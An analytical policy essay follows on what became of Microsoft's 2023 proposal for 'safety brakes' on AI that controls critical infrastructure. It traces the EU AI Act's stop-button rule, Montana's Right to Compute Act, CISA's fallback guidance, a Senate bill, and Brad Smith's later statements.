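Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was among the first to respond to the blueprint. His essay on "the Coming Battle over Computational Control" is dated 29 May, four days after Microsoft's announcement, according to a list of his writings in Technology Liberation Front's *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk?* (2023). He later argued that a government would need "Orwellian" surveillance to stop unlicensed developers from training advanced models, according to the R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, an extract from a TIME article. He also doubted that China would follow the same rules. In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he argued more broadly that no major power will restrain itself while its rivals continue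 to advance.

People with quite different politics shared the concern about surveillance. At the hearing, Ossoff asked how anyone could police a dangerous model without an inconceivable level of internet monitoring once the model was small enough to carry around. Hartzog feared that governments would try anyway, and thought it was impossible to capture the whole chain of AI development. Dally added that even very large models would fit on a big USB drive.

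Smith replied that banks have had to know their customers for about 30 years, and that the system has done a lot of good, though it isn't perfect. He expected like-minded governments to coordinate international rules before any global body did. In his written testimony, he accepted that customer checks have to be balanced against privacy and freedom of expression, and argued that this was possible if the law focused on the riskiest uses. The banking comparison works reasonably well for cloud companies, which can see who rents their computers, but not for a model that someone has copied onto their own machine, because no intermediary is there to check who uses it.

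Enforcing a brake requirement is far easier. Power and water companies are large, stay in one place and already answer to regulators, so an inspector can visit the control room, ask what software is running and watch the staff switch it off. A utility could hide an AI system from its regulator, but finding it wouldn't require monitoring the public's computers. China's cooperation also matters less, because a working brake protects an American power grid from its own faulty AI whatever other countries do.

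## What became of the idea in law, 2023 to 2026

Few legislators have required safety brakes, though such a duty may be easier to enforce than a licence for models. The European Union included a stop function requirement in its AI Act, then postponed it until December 2027. Montana nearly required a shutdown capability in 2025 but required a written policy instead. US federal agencies have published detailed but non-binding advice.

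### The European Union's stop button

The EU was already negotiating the AI Act when Microsoft released its blueprint, and Smith took the proposal to Brussels a month later. *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023) presented the brakes as a good fit with the Act, which would make developers of high-risk systems responsible for the necessary safety measures. Two paragraphs later, it repeated the line from the blueprint's foreword that operators would build the brakes.

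He didn't want to wait for the Act to apply, so he asked the G7 countries to include brakes and licences for highly capable models in a voluntary code. They would then write the code into their national systems. He also suggested that high-risk AI, including AI in power and water systems, could need new international agencies modelled on the one that sets common safety standards for aviation.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to apply in stages. It puts the main responsibility for high-risk systems on developers, which it calls providers. *Article 14*, whose official text is on the European Commission's site, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The operator's staff must be able to spot anomalies, override the system's output, interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that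 lets it halt in a safe state, and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

This is close to Microsoft's second step but less strict. Staff need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a developer may sometimes specify a measure for the operator to carry out instead of building it in. Article 14 doesn't require the operator to test the stop button. It also requires the AI system, not the infrastructure, to halt in a safe state, so a developer could argue that software which shuts down properly complies even if the grid is left unbalanced. A regulator could reasonably reply that the article's stated aim is to minimise risks to health and safety.

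The Act's scope differs more from Microsoft's proposal. Microsoft wanted brakes on AI that controls infrastructure, while the Act covers AI used as a "safety component" in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page include a system that adjusts traffic lights, which fits Microsoft's proposal, but also a fire alarm controller in a datacenter, a water pressure sensor, and a translation tool for transport control rooms and drivers. Several of these are more like safety brakes themselves than like the systems Microsoft wanted to put brakes on. Stopping an AI fire alarm leaves the building without an alarm, so its safe state has to include another way to detect a fire.

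The Commission's list of exclusions is harder to follow. It excludes a system that forecasts imbalances on the grid, for example every 15 minutes, because the link between the system and the harm is not direct, though the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability and the electricity supply. Software that detects anomalies in grid data appears on both lists. It counts as high-risk if it supports decisions about matters such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check. A utility could easily have software that does both.

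*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI used only for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or automation, with no safety aspect, no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI system that balances a regional grid should still count, even though its developer might well call it an optimisation tool, because a blackout can endanger people who depend on medical equipment.

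The Commission's draft guidelines, however, require a safety component to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). They also cover only operators that a government has designated as "critical entities", so the same product could be high-risk at one water company and unregulated at a neighbouring one. An operator does not have to tell the developer that it has been designated, but it can require compliance in its purchasing documents. The consultation on the draft closed in June, before the EU adopted the new definition, so the Commission may have to revise the draft.

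The July amendment also postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and it took effect six days before they were due to apply, as the National Law Review (2026) reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same new date. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were running late.

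Even then, many systems will fall outside the Act. McCann FitzGerald notes that AI already in use before the deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly, while systems that public authorities use have until August 2030 to comply. A private water company could install an AI controller in November 2027 and run it for years without the Act requiring a stop button. The company would also have a reason not to improve the design, since a significant change would bring the controller under the Act.

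### Montana's Senate Bill 212

Montana's shutdown duty began as a small part of the Right to Compute Act, which Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced on 24 January 2025. The bill's main purpose was to stop state and local government from restricting the lawful use of computers, software and AI unless the restriction was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) compares this standard to strict scrutiny, the toughest test US courts apply to laws.

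As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) also put three duties on any operator that let AI control critical infrastructure, wholly or in part:

- It had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".
- When carrying out a full shutdown, it had to consider the disruption this might cause.
- It had to review every year, and test, a policy that included a fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without the AI.

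The bill improved on Microsoft's proposal in one important respect by requiring something to take over when the AI stopped. It also recognised that stopping can do harm. But it put no figure on a "reasonable" time, set no penalties, and placed the duties on operators alone, even when they bought their AI from a supplier.

On 25 February the Senate's energy and technology committee passed an amended bill. The Montana Legislature's amended text replaces all three duties with a duty to develop a risk management policy, and the state's present code, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), has the same wording. The policy must be "reasonable" and consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the duty.

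The operator writes this policy after deploying the system and has no deadline. The code doesn't require a test, an annual review, a fallback or a way to switch the AI off. A court might find a policy without an off switch unreasonable, but the operator only has to consider the outside guidance, not follow it. The drafting also looks hurried, since the code refers to an AI standard called "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably meaning ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI systems.

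The amendment also narrowed the duty to "critical" AI, meaning a system designed and deployed to make a "consequential decision" or to be a substantial factor in one. As MultiState points out, the law doesn't define "consequential decision." The phrase fits a mortgage decision better than an order to a power plant, so a utility could argue that the law doesn't cover its grid controller.

A less obvious change, to the bill's list of compelling interests that could justify restricting computing, may matter more in the long run. The original list included ensuring that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The amended list refers instead to ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a state agency that wanted to require brakes could still argue that its reason was compelling, but it could no longer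 cite the statute for support. Montana may now find it harder to require a brake than if it had passed no law.

The Senate passed the amended bill 50-0 on 1 March, the House passed it 61-38 on 28 March, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April (Olness and Dietrich, 2025). *Senate Bill 212*, their page in the Montana Free Press's legislative tracker, still describes the law in its headline as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". That was a fair description of the bill in January, but not of the law.

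The weaker version seems to be the one that spread. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, adopted a Right to Compute Act in August 2025, and Ohio legislators introduced their own bill that summer. Taylor Barkley, who supports such laws, writes in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that the model bill closely follows Montana's structure and that Ohio's pairs the right to compute with risk management for infrastructure. He mentions no shutdown duty in either. Arizona's 2025 law is narrower still and only prevents local governments from restricting computing at home.

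### Federal advice and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework for AI in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. According to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*, the framework divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. Microsoft had proposed a similar division but wanted the duties to be required by law, while the department's framework is voluntary.

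The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more specific advice on 3 December 2025 in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators.

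The guidance fills the largest gap in Microsoft's four steps. CISA and its partners tell operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for switching back, such as when the AI performs too poorly, and their emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace it. They should start testing away from the live plant and make the tests more realistic over time, eventually including physical hardware. They should also negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features themselves, which would help a utility that can't alter its supplier's software.

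The agencies are more cautious than Smith was about giving AI control. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. This advice is closer to the rule Nvidia's William Dally suggested to the Senate in 2023, and just as hard to apply to a grid controller that acts every few seconds. The agencies also warn that staff may lose their manual skills, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

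An operator that took every action in CISA's document would have a better brake than Microsoft asked for, but CISA states that all of the actions are voluntary. The operators most likely to act on it are careful ones that might have taken many of these precautions anyway.

Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had used the phrase "safety brakes" for consumer protection, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers would have to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay a fine of $1 million a day. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

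Like other rules aimed at the most powerful models, the bill would not cover an AI system built specifically to control a power grid. Nextgov's coverage mentions no separate duty for AI that runs infrastructure. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026.

The table compares these measures with Microsoft's first three steps and adds the fallback that Microsoft left out. None of the measures has an equivalent of the fourth step, licensed datacenters.

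| Measure | AI covered | Brake | Operator testing | Fallback | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Safety components of critical infrastructure | Yes, where "appropriate and proportionate" | No | Only a "safe state" | No, applies from December 2027 |
| Montana bill as introduced | Any AI controlling critical infrastructure | Yes, a duty on operators | Yes | Yes | No, amended before passage |
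| Montana law | "Critical" AI controlling critical infrastructure | No | No | No | Yes, but only to write a policy |
| CISA guidance | AI in operational technology | Advised | Advised | Advised | No, voluntary |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Models above a computing threshold | No | No | No | No, not enacted |

### Microsoft's position after 2023

Smith called for a safety brake again in October 2026, but before then he had also pressed Washington for quite different things. On 8 May 2025 he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee about competition with China. In *Winning the AI race*, Smith (2025) named three priorities: faster innovation, wider adoption of AI, and exports to American allies. He argued for government support throughout the industry using the same three layers of AI that he had used in 2023 to explain where licences should apply. He said AI datacenters needed Congress to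 help expand the power grid.

Lima-Strong reported in *Transcript* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) that Smith and the other three witnesses at the hearing urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong singled out OpenAI's Altman, not Smith, as an example of a leader whose stance had shifted. Smith still saw some role for government. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST's help with standards, he said yes, while Altman said he didn't think so (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). The testimony therefore shows a change of emphasis, which the subject of the hearing partly explains, but it doesn't show that Smith had abandoned the brakes.

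By the summer of 2026, Microsoft's Brad Smith was complaining about a lack of rules. In June, the Commerce Department had used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Both restrictions had eased by 9 July, when Fortune published an interview with Smith, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026). "What we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules," Smith said, adding that businesses couldn't plan without them.

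Smith thought the government was right to act on an urgent risk and that the most advanced models need assessment before release. He objected that officials' only tool was an export control. He wanted them to have what they needed without being "heavy-handed". This is consistent with his 2023 case for licensing advanced models, although he didn't mention licences or safety brakes in the remarks Nolan reported.

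The Anthropic case is still relevant to the brakes because it shows that a government could order a stop, which the blueprint had left open. According to Smith, the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable after the company refused to do so voluntarily. A British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight. If a utility had been running its grid controller on one of those models over the internet, it could have lost the controller too, for reasons unrelated to how the grid was performing.

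Smith told Nolan that foreign customers would not buy American AI without confidence in "continuity of supply", and called for "technology assurance" to give them that confidence. A fallback controller on a utility's own premises would protect the utility better, because it could take over whether the AI had malfunctioned or a government had withdrawn it.
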